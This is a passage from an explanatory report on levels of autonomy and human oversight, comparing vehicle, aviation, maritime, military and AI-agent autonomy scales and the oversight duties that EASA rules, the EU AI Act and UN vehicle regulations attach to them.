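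Fisher and colleagues note that designers of many of the systems they compare restrict the scope so that the system can reach a high level of autonomy. A shuttle on one private road and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be at SAE level 4, although the taxi is much harder to build and test. The last step of the SAE scale is a change of scope. A level 4 vehicle drives itself only under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, while a level 5 vehicle can do so wherever a person reasonably could.

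Fisher and colleagues also add a "low autonomy" grade that the SAE scale lacks, for straightforward tasks that a machine does with no human ready to take over. That grade would suit the co-pilot software when it tunes radios, but not when it calls a go-around.

### The case against levels, and a reply

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them unhelpful to designers. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

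A drone can be at two levels of autonomy at once if it takes off and follows its route without help while a person decides where to point its camera. If a storm makes the route unsafe and the operator chooses a new one by hand, the level for navigation changes. The board points out that Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and machine were interacting at a given moment, but military planners had turned them into successive goals for developers.

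According to the board, this led to brittle designs, which worked in expected conditions but needed extra people when conditions changed. The board based this judgement on the programmes that the task force observed, not on a comparison of projects with and without levels. One striking example is the staffing of drone patrols, which an autonomy level for the aircraft would not have shown. Planners had expected about 20 continuous patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.

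The board wanted designers to examine a system from three viewpoints instead. Designers would ask how software supports each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, follow the division of work through the start, middle and end of a mission, and look for trade-offs, such as software that finds the best plan for expected conditions but adapts badly to surprises.

A description of the system would help a certifier more than a single level of autonomy, because it covers the whole team. But it would take much longer to produce, and two reviewers might well describe the same system differently.

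Law and licensing need categories. Rating each of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four functions on ten levels would give 10,000 possible profiles. A licensing authority cannot write a driving test for each, and a driver needs to know before a journey whether she may sleep. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle reaches a certain degree of autonomy. The brief describes this as a useful parallel for AI agents.

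The British example also suggests that the categories need not be numbered levels. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. These two of the four facts above are enough to decide whether the occupant has a driver's duties.

Under SAE's rule, the level depends on which feature is engaged, so a vehicle can change level during a trip. This partly answers the board's objection. A regulator could therefore use broad categories to assign duties and liability. The certificate's operating envelope would then list who acts, monitors and takes over for each function, and the staffing this requires.

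### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Data Agents* (2026) proposes six levels of autonomy for AI agents that manage and analyse data, inspired by the J3016 scale for road vehicles. A level 4 agent needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions, and a level 5 agent would invent methods that go beyond existing ones. The step from level 4 to level 5 does not change who must act when the agent fails, so a certifier would learn little from it.

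*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The paper illustrates the levels with a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, using one agent whose model, tools and environment stay the same throughout.

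| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user which topics to explore |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs something like a password or a confirmation |
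| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The example separates autonomy from capability, because the agent is equally capable at every level. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency but may run all day without supervision. This distinction resembles the one between level and scope. It also complicates the view in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* that higher levels demand more rigorous controls, because an unsupervised agent with only a calculator could do less harm than a closely supervised one with access to a company's bank account.

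The user's role shows who acts and, to some extent, who monitors, but it shows less about the fallback. A level 4 agent turns to its user when it recognises that it is stuck, but if it misreads a dataset without noticing, the mistake may go undetected. The levels also set no time limit for the user's answer. This hardly matters for a research report, which can wait, but it would matter for an agent that controlled a pump or traded shares.

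### Certificates for AI agents

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government agency, nonprofit organisation or company, should issue "autonomy certificates" for AI agents. Each certificate would state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. A developer would submit a working agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

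The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent or its environment changed. For example, a new tool that lets the agent edit a database could create new situations in which it should ask for approval. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. This is sensible, but an issuer would need to decide whether a new version of the underlying model was minor, since it might change how often the agent asks for approval.

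They also expect certificates to help people who combine agents from different developers. A group made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group made up only of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Suppose an agent that handles refunds must get 90% of cases right to pass. It gets 70% right working alone, 80% with a user who can approve or reject its actions, and 93% with a user who also gives advice. The evaluation would place it at level 3, the highest level at which it passed.

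This method seems to bring capability back into the measurement. The refund agent might be rated level 3 because it makes many mistakes, even if its developer designed it to pay refunds without consulting anyone. The certificate would then understate how independently it acts. An issuer should therefore also test what the agent does when nobody answers its requests. An agent limited to level 4 should wait for a required approval, however long it takes.

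The level of autonomy is also an unreliable guide to danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself (level 5) with one that needs a user's simple approval to do so (level 4). They conclude that the two pose similar risks in practice.

### What happened to the levels in 2026

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. One of the researchers had helped create the scale, so the index is not an independent check of whether the scale works.

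Many products did not fit a single level. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation might be at level 1 and a long research task at levels 3 to 5. Browser agents, which operate websites for their users, were mostly at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while people used them to design an agent, but the finished agent, started by an event such as a new email, often ran at levels 3 to 5. This supports the Defense Science Board's objection that a system can be at several levels. It also suggests that a certificate should cover the agent a business runs, not just the platform used to build it.

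Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, even though these four act autonomously. Feng and colleagues' scale gives the user an emergency off-switch even at level 5, so an agent without one would fall outside the scale. The four agents may still have an undocumented off-switch.

A user can also change an agent's level of autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, are more likely than new users to let it act without asking. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, would track such changes by continuously assessing autonomy from records of an agent's tasks. The records would show how independently the agent has worked, but not what it might do in a new situation.

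In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) note that the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measure specific capabilities rather than dimensions such as autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate capability and autonomy separately. They criticise Feng and colleagues' levels for lacking a procedure to assess an agent's capability and the consequences of giving it more autonomy.

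In their procedure, reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 to C5. That rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow it, from A1 to A5. They then check whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, move down one level at a time until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application. The company applied this procedure to a data engineering agent and allowed it less autonomy than its capability rating permitted.

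Zheng and colleagues emphasize whether people can undo an action. At A3, an agent's actions need human approval, a way to reverse them, or some other means of limiting the harm. They consider a change to stored computer code reversible, but not a command to an industrial chemical process. Reversibility affects how long the fallback has to respond, because a person can correct a code change the next day but may have only seconds to stop a chemical reaction. The lower levels are less clear, since A2 seems to permit less action than A1. An agent at A1 may carry out small tasks when a person calls it, while an agent at A2 may only give advice.

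*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates autonomy from permission to act. On its scale from A0 to A4, an agent at A2 needs approval for any consequential action, and one at A3 may act by itself within bounded authority. The paper does not claim that these levels apply universally, which is wise because the meaning of "level 3" already varies so much.

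| Scale | Meaning of level 3 |
|---|---|
| SAE International, road vehicles | The vehicle drives, and a person takes over on request |
| Grades of automation, trains | The train drives itself with an attendant aboard |
| Feng and colleagues, AI agents | The agent plans and acts, and consults its user |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversal or other safeguards |
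| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, AI agents | The agent acts by itself within a bounded authority |

At A4, the highest level in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent may also delegate authority to subordinate agents. A certifier might approve one clerk supervising one such agent and later find that she is responsible for twenty agents. To prevent this, the certificate would have to limit how many subordinates the agent can appoint and state whether those subordinates can appoint others.

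## How much human oversight do the rules require at each degree of autonomy?

A level of autonomy has little legal meaning until a regulator attaches duties to it. EASA, the European aviation regulator, is setting such duties for AI in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It classifies systems by who decides and who acts, then sets out what the person must be able to do and what the applicant must prove.

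Little of this is binding yet. EASA publishes concept papers describing what it expects to require of applicants. Issue 02 (2024) covers levels 1 and 2, and the proposed Issue 03 (2026) adds level 3. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that the agency was already applying the early papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design.

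| EASA level | What the machine may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gather and analyse information | Decides and acts |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Help to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Decide and act on tasks fixed in advance | Directs, oversees and can override at any time |
| 2B, collaboration | Decide and act on tasks that can change hands during the operation | Oversees and can override, while sharing information and tasks with the machine |
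| 3A, advanced automation | Decide and act with full authority | Safeguards the operation from a distance |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decide and act with full authority | Takes no part in the operation |

### Level 1: the machine assists

At level 1, nothing takes effect until a person acts. One level 1A tool uses aviation incident reports to draft hazard scenarios for safety analysts. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document used for certification. This review protects better against false alarms than against omissions, because the expert can reject a far-fetched scenario but may not notice one that the tool failed to suggest.

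Checking a tool's outputs can reduce what the applicant has to prove. EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators in 2026 that a software tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is dependable, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

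Even at level 1, an applicant has a lot to demonstrate. The first four objectives in EASA's Issue 02 cover the team as much as the machine. The applicant must list the system's intended users, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training (CO-01), and their goals and main tasks when using it (CO-02). It must also define the system's boundaries (CO-03) and write a concept of operations (CO-04) that explains who does each task, under what conditions, and what happens when the system performs badly.

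The concept of operations is close to the operating envelope that a team certificate needs. None of the four objectives includes a supervision ratio, but an applicant could list one among the operating limitations.

Certifying the machine requires a different kind of evidence, because engineers can trace each behaviour of conventional software to a written requirement but cannot do this for a model that has learned from examples. EASA therefore wants applicants to show that the training data represent the conditions of use and that testing has left no gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the range of conditions into cells and check the data and the model's stability in each. If an engineer splits each condition into ten bands, three conditions (such as altitude,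 visibility and wind) give 1,000 cells and six give a million, so the checks take a lot of work even when the machine only advises.

### Level 2: the machine acts under oversight

A level 2 system can select and carry out an action. The person keeps full oversight, can override the system at any time and remains accountable for the operation. One example in Issue 02 is a Boeing system that taxis an aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* reports that the crew monitors the system and can override or disconnect it.

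EASA allows either the person or the machine to take decisions at level 2. The AI co-pilot in the go-around example would therefore be at level 2 whether it waited for the pilot to confirm or climbed without asking and let her override it. The pilot confused these two arrangements, and a certificate that gave only the level would not have cleared up her confusion.

The concept of operations might have done so, because it has to specify who does each task. EASA's principles allow a task to be assigned to the person or the machine, but not both at once. In the go-around, neither was responsible for starting the climb.

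Levels 2A and 2B differ in how the person and the machine divide tasks. At 2A, the designer decides in advance which tasks the machine performs in each situation, and the machine reports what it is doing. At 2B, the person and the machine pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they work. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI system manages speed, including the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. They must communicate constantly because each needs to know what the other is doing.

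This flexibility makes a 2B system much harder to test. Suppose six tasks can each be assigned to either the pilot or the machine. A 2A system with one fixed arrangement for each of five phases of flight has five arrangements to examine. A 2B system could have 2⁶ = 64 arrangements and 4,032 changes from one to another. The designer can forbid many of these, but then has to show that the system blocks them and that the pilot always knows which arrangement is in force.

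Some pilots think even level 2 goes too far. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority, however limited, in safety-critical work. The association's position would keep responsibility clear, but it would also stop AI from acting when a person cannot act in time. Conventional software could still do so, and it is hard to see why the two should be treated differently. The association also demands that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, which is easier to defend.

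### Level 3: the machine has full authority

In Issue 02, EASA only outlined level 3 and noted that giving a machine full authority would require new thinking about accountability. It considered existing accountability arrangements unaffected at levels 1 and 2.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an anonymous blogger's guide to the opening chapters of Issue 03, gives the fullest public account of what the issue proposes. It describes two alternatives to constant human monitoring. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful human.

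Remote oversight depends on the machine detecting its own failures. If an air taxi misreads its altitude but assigns the reading high confidence, it sends no alert, and the supervisor on the ground has no reason to check. An applicant would need to measure both how often the machine fails and how often it fails without detecting it.

Delegated oversight moves this problem to a second machine, which has to catch what the first one missed. The second machine helps only if it fails for different reasons. If each misses one hazard in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss about one in a million. But if they share a camera, fog can make both miss the same hazard, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds.

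The applicant can gather some of the evidence before the machine has any authority. mefby describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real operations to collect data. A shadow system could record what it would have done on thousands of flights, and engineers could compare this with what the crews did. But the data would not show the consequences of the system's choices, because the crew's decisions determine what happens next.

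Several of these proposals may change. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026, and in September EASA still called it a proposed issue.

### How far Europe's aviation rules have got

EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the specifications are generic, and a second proposal planned for 2026 would build them into the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March, but that EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal as of 10 September.

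The second proposal matters most for teams because the regulations EASA intends to amend include those for licensing aircrew and air traffic controllers as well as those for equipment. EASA could therefore require a pilot's training to cover the division of tasks that the designer declared for the machine.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at 3B until 2050. But EASA gave no such dates when it described its programme to Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026.

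### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EASA's specifications must also implement part of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used in areas such as recruitment, education and essential services. The oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and its context of use.

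Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do, but not how many people a system needs or how quickly they must respond. She must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. She must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

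The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a recruitment system, the provider might supply a screen that explains each rejection, and the employer would have to appoint a recruiter who is allowed to overturn rejections. If the employer gives her 500 rejections an hour to review, the screen and the authority are of little use. A certifier who examined only the provider's design would not discover this workload problem.

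The rule is more precise for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. These systems have little autonomy because they only suggest matches, but lawmakers required a second person because a false match can seriously harm an innocent person.

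Companies can't avoid these duties just by adding a person. *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook* (Popescu, 2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines look at how an organisation makes decisions in practice, so a label such as "assistive" or "human-in-the-loop" does not automatically exempt a system from high-risk status. Software that only tidies the formatting of job applications may fall outside the category because it does not materially influence who gets the job.

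The duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the European Union postponed them days before the earlier date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The supporting standards are also unfinished. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the Union has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) found three draft standards open for public comment, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. The European standards bodies were still preparing most of the others. None of the three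 drafts deals specifically with human oversight, so a provider has to interpret "commensurate" for itself.

Article 14 applies to aircraft, cars and marine equipment only indirectly. Under the Act, the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for these sectors, which in aviation it does through EASA. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 14. Level 3 poses a difficulty because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", and an operational oversight system is not a person. EASA will probably have to show that a person can still stop the aircraft's AI or change its limits, even if software monitors it.

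### A driver on call

The UN's vehicle regulations are more exact than Article 14 about when a person must respond. UN Regulation No. 157 covers SAE level 3 cars that keep their lane on a motorway by themselves. To make sure the driver can take over, the car checks that she is in her seat with her belt fastened and monitors signs of attention such as eye or head movements. If it detects too few, it warns her, and if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it signals her to take over.

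When the car asks the driver to take over, it normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it must keep driving safely in the meantime. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. A car that gave its driver only eight seconds, as the truck approaching the cones did in the last section, could be at SAE level 3 and still break the UN rule.

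A newer draft UN regulation covers automated driving more broadly, including vehicles with no driver. A working group approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote due in June. The ten-second rule has no purpose when nobody is in the driver's seat, and the burden moves to the manufacturer, which must present a safety case, run a safety management system that authorities can audit, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. Human oversight is still necessary, but engineers and auditors do much of it instead of a driver.

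### A master ashore, a commander before launch

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has kept one person responsible at every degree of autonomy. Its early work used four degrees, from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one. While drafting a code for autonomous ships, member states agreed that each ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The organisation scheduled a voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and plans a mandatory one that would take effect in 2032.

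A ship at the highest degree therefore resembles EASA's level 3B in what the machine does, but the person's role is different. The master may have nothing to do for days. Yet if the ship's software fails to recognise a fishing boat, investigators will ask whether the master could have intervened and why she didn't. A radio link and a stop command are not enough if the shore display doesn't show the boat, so the means to intervene must include some way of finding out that intervention is necessary.

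US defence policy places much of the human decision-making before a weapon is activated. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It lets an activated weapon select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, provided that the weapon has passed senior officials' reviews before development and before entering service.

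The commander then exercises judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive calls for designs that complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't must break off or get further instructions from its operator. For example, a commander may release a drone over a stretch of sea for 30 minutes because she knows that only enemy ships are there. Her judgement holds for that area and that half hour, so if a ferry may arrive after 40 minutes, the time limit matters more than any override button.

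The directive exempts some weapons from the senior reviews, including certain supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attack. When several missiles approach together, a person may not have time to approve each interception. The exemption depends on the situation and the target as well as the weapon's autonomy. A gun that is exempt when it defends a crewed ship would need the reviews, even with the same software, if its operator wanted to use it to hunt for vehicles in a town.

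### Remote assistance without a standard

US robotaxi companies have put highly autonomous vehicles into service without any federal rule on the people who assist them. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their vehicles. This is the most serious gap, because nobody outside a company can check its supervision ratio without that figure.

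The companies did disclose some delays. Average one-way delays between vehicle and staff ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not given in the report |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not given in the report |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given in the report |
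| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not given in the report |
| Zoox | Not given in the report | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

These delays matter most when a person drives remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 3.3 metres in that time, so a remote driver would see it 3.3 metres behind its real position. The office acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance, where the person gives advice and the car does the driving. If an adviser takes ten seconds to judge from a picture whether the road ahead of a stationary car is closed, another quarter of a second hardly matters. In the San Francisco power cut, the harmful delays came from the queue for staff, which measurements of network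 delay do not include.

Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, whereas other companies' staff only give advice. Delay matters more for remote driving than for advice, but Tesla provided neither an average delay nor a worst case.

Licence requirements also vary. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. No other company in the inquiry had a similar policy, although Motional employed a few people who could not obtain a licence because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that remote staff should generally hold a US licence because road rules differ between countries. The argument is reasonable, but a regulator would need a separate test for the main skill of the job, understanding a stranger's traffic problem quickly from camera images, because a licence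 test does not cover it.

The companies say their vehicles do the driving and can do it safely without help. According to Markey's office, all seven said the automated system would reject dangerous or outdated advice. Several added that a vehicle unable to reach staff in time would enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Waymo also argued that network quality matters more than distance, though its delay was two-thirds longer for overseas staff than for domestic staff.

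If the assurance about bad advice is correct, remote staff are more like a help desk than a safety system, and light rules would be enough. The office doubts the assurance because a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Markey has criticised the industry before, and his report relies on figures that the companies measured in their own ways. But the companies are on record as refusing to disclose request rates, and they could answer much of the criticism by publishing them.

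### Does more autonomy mean less oversight?

Markey's office also argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when a vehicle has no safety driver. This contradicts the common idea that people can do less as machines become more autonomous. Both views are partly right, because with more autonomy a person spends less time on each machine, but everyone else has to prove more.

A delivery company might automate its vans gradually. At first, a driver controls the van and the software warns her about hazards. Next, the van drives while she watches the road. Later, the vans travel empty, and staff in a control room respond to their requests. Eventually the requests become rare, and staff mostly decide where and in what weather the vans may drive, then study records from the whole fleet for signs of trouble.

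Each change removes an opportunity to catch the van's mistakes before they do harm. Suppose the regulator will tolerate one uncorrected dangerous decision in every 100,000. The van's own error rate may then be no higher than:

permitted error rate = tolerated rate/(1 − share of errors that people catch)

The van may make one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions if people catch 90% of the errors, but only one in 100,000 if they catch none in time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 decisions in a row without a dangerous error. The stricter limit requires about 300,000.

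| What the person does | Share of errors caught in time | Permitted error rate | Error-free decisions needed in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with advice from the machine | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Monitors and can take over | 80% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Answers the machine's requests | 60% | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Sets limits and reviews records | 0% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

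The shares are invented, so they don't show whether real people catch close to 80% of errors. The 60% for answering requests assumes that the van detects two-thirds of its dangerous errors in time to request help, and that staff resolve nine-tenths of those. An applicant could improve the figure by making the van better at detecting its own errors, but hiring more staff would not help with the third it never reports.

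The people who set limits and review records need different skills from a driver. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes how this could work in air traffic control. Experienced controllers would continually test the AI system, compare notes across sectors to find recurring errors, and decide when colleagues should use it. They would also need some knowledge of AI and software.

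Mistakes by the people who set the vans' limits also endanger more people than a driver's mistakes do. A driver who misjudges a bend endangers one van and those near it, while an engineer who sets the fleet's speed limit too high endangers people at every bend on every route, perhaps for weeks before anyone notices the error in the records. So a regulator that relaxes its requirements for drivers as vans become more autonomous should tighten those for the people who set the limits. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) makes the related argument that regulators of air taxis must define the machine's authority as well as certify the machine. For example, someone has to decide whether an air taxi may choose a new route in mid-flight, and be accountable for that decision.

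### Why severity has to count as well

In the van example, the regulator tolerated one dangerous error in 100,000. That figure should depend on how much harm an error could do, which the degree of autonomy does not measure.

Suppose an AI tool shows a pilot where the runway is in fog. The tool has no authority, and she catches nine out of ten of its errors, but one she misses could destroy the aircraft. If the regulator tolerates one uncaught error in ten million, the tool may make one error in a million. A robot that sweeps an empty warehouse at night has full authority and nobody watches it, but its errors only leave the floor dirty. If the owner tolerates one error in 1,000, the robot may make one in 1,000. The pilot's tool has to be a thousand times more reliable than the robot, although it is far less autonomous.

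EASA accounts for this by giving each system an assurance level based on the harm a failure could do. For airborne equipment, level A covers failures that could be catastrophic and level D covers those with minor effects. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only in components below level B, and models that learn without labels only in components at level D. These limits apply whatever the system's degree of autonomy. If the AI co-pilot used a learned model to decide when an approach had become unstable, EASA might well refuse it on these grounds, even if a pilot approved every go-around.

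EASA told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 also classifies AI systems by authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. A regulator that considered only severity would treat the fog display the same as a system that lands the aircraft by itself, because both could cause a crash. Yet only the display leaves the pilot a chance to notice the error.

The size of a fleet also affects severity. A fault in one van's sensor may cause one collision, while a fault in an update sent to 3,000 vans can cause many at once. An assessor who considered only a single van would rate the two faults equally. The company could limit the harm by sending each update to 30 vans first, a form of human oversight that doesn't require anyone to watch the road.

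Certification has traditionally considered the consequences of a system's failure and given no credit for accidents that the system prevents. According to mefby, EASA proposes in Issue 03 to lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

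That exception excludes some of the systems that could save the most lives. For example, a system that lands a small aircraft after its only pilot collapses scores badly on both autonomy and severity, because it has full authority, nobody aboard can oversee it, and a failure would probably kill everyone. But without it, the passengers would almost certainly die, so even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of them. EASA would have good reason to demand much stronger evidence that the system never takes over from a healthy pilot.

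## Can people provide the oversight that certification assumes?

In the delivery-van example, we assumed that people caught 90% of the van's dangerous errors while driving it and 80% while monitoring it. An applicant who wants credit for a human supervisor needs measured figures, and decades of research suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves.

### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

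Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The designer leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so after years of watching, someone who once ran the process well may be out of practice when a failure occurs, which is when the job demands the most skill. *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's warning that the operator may also inherit "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer could not work out how to automate.

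*Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes Duncan's similar 1987 observation that a more reliable plant gives its operator less chance to practise intervening. A supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year with a machine that fails every 1,000 hours sees two faults a year. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, she sees one every five years and may change jobs before seeing any.

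As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen) and become less likely to take over successfully. Endsley (2017) calls this the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy*.

Skill and attention are separate problems. A pilot may fail to notice that she needs to take over, even if she still flies well, or she may notice immediately but not remember what to do.

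Some recent evidence from medicine suggests that working with AI may weaken people's own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

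Monitoring can fail even without boredom. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated drone delivery service in which five electric vehicles make 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a degraded battery, and if no team member detected this, it would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information and when each check took place. No form of monitoring was perfect. When team members had more tasks, they made their checks too late to help or skipped them. The team members were computer models, which can't get bored, so the failures came from the timing of the work and how information was distributed. Real people would also have lapses in attention.

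However, people who have to act on what they see may monitor much better than people who only watch. Neogi and colleagues point out that a 1951 report by Paul Fitts, which researchers often cite as saying that people are hopeless at monitoring, said only that they are poor *passive* monitors.

### What happens when the automation fails

The broadest summary of the laboratory evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better while the automation worked, and their workload tended to fall. But they understood the situation less well, and did worse when the automation failed.

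The losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. In EASA's scheme, that boundary falls between levels 1A and 1B, which is lower than a regulator might expect. A person may therefore start to lose her grasp of the situation while she still makes every decision.

The meta-analysis mostly summarised effects by whether they were statistically significant, so a certifier cannot get a miss rate from it. It supports the direction of the effect, but an applicant still has to measure the size of the effect for its own machine.

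*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times for drivers to take back control from an automated car, drawn from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a mean of about 2.7. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or if the car alerted them by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal.

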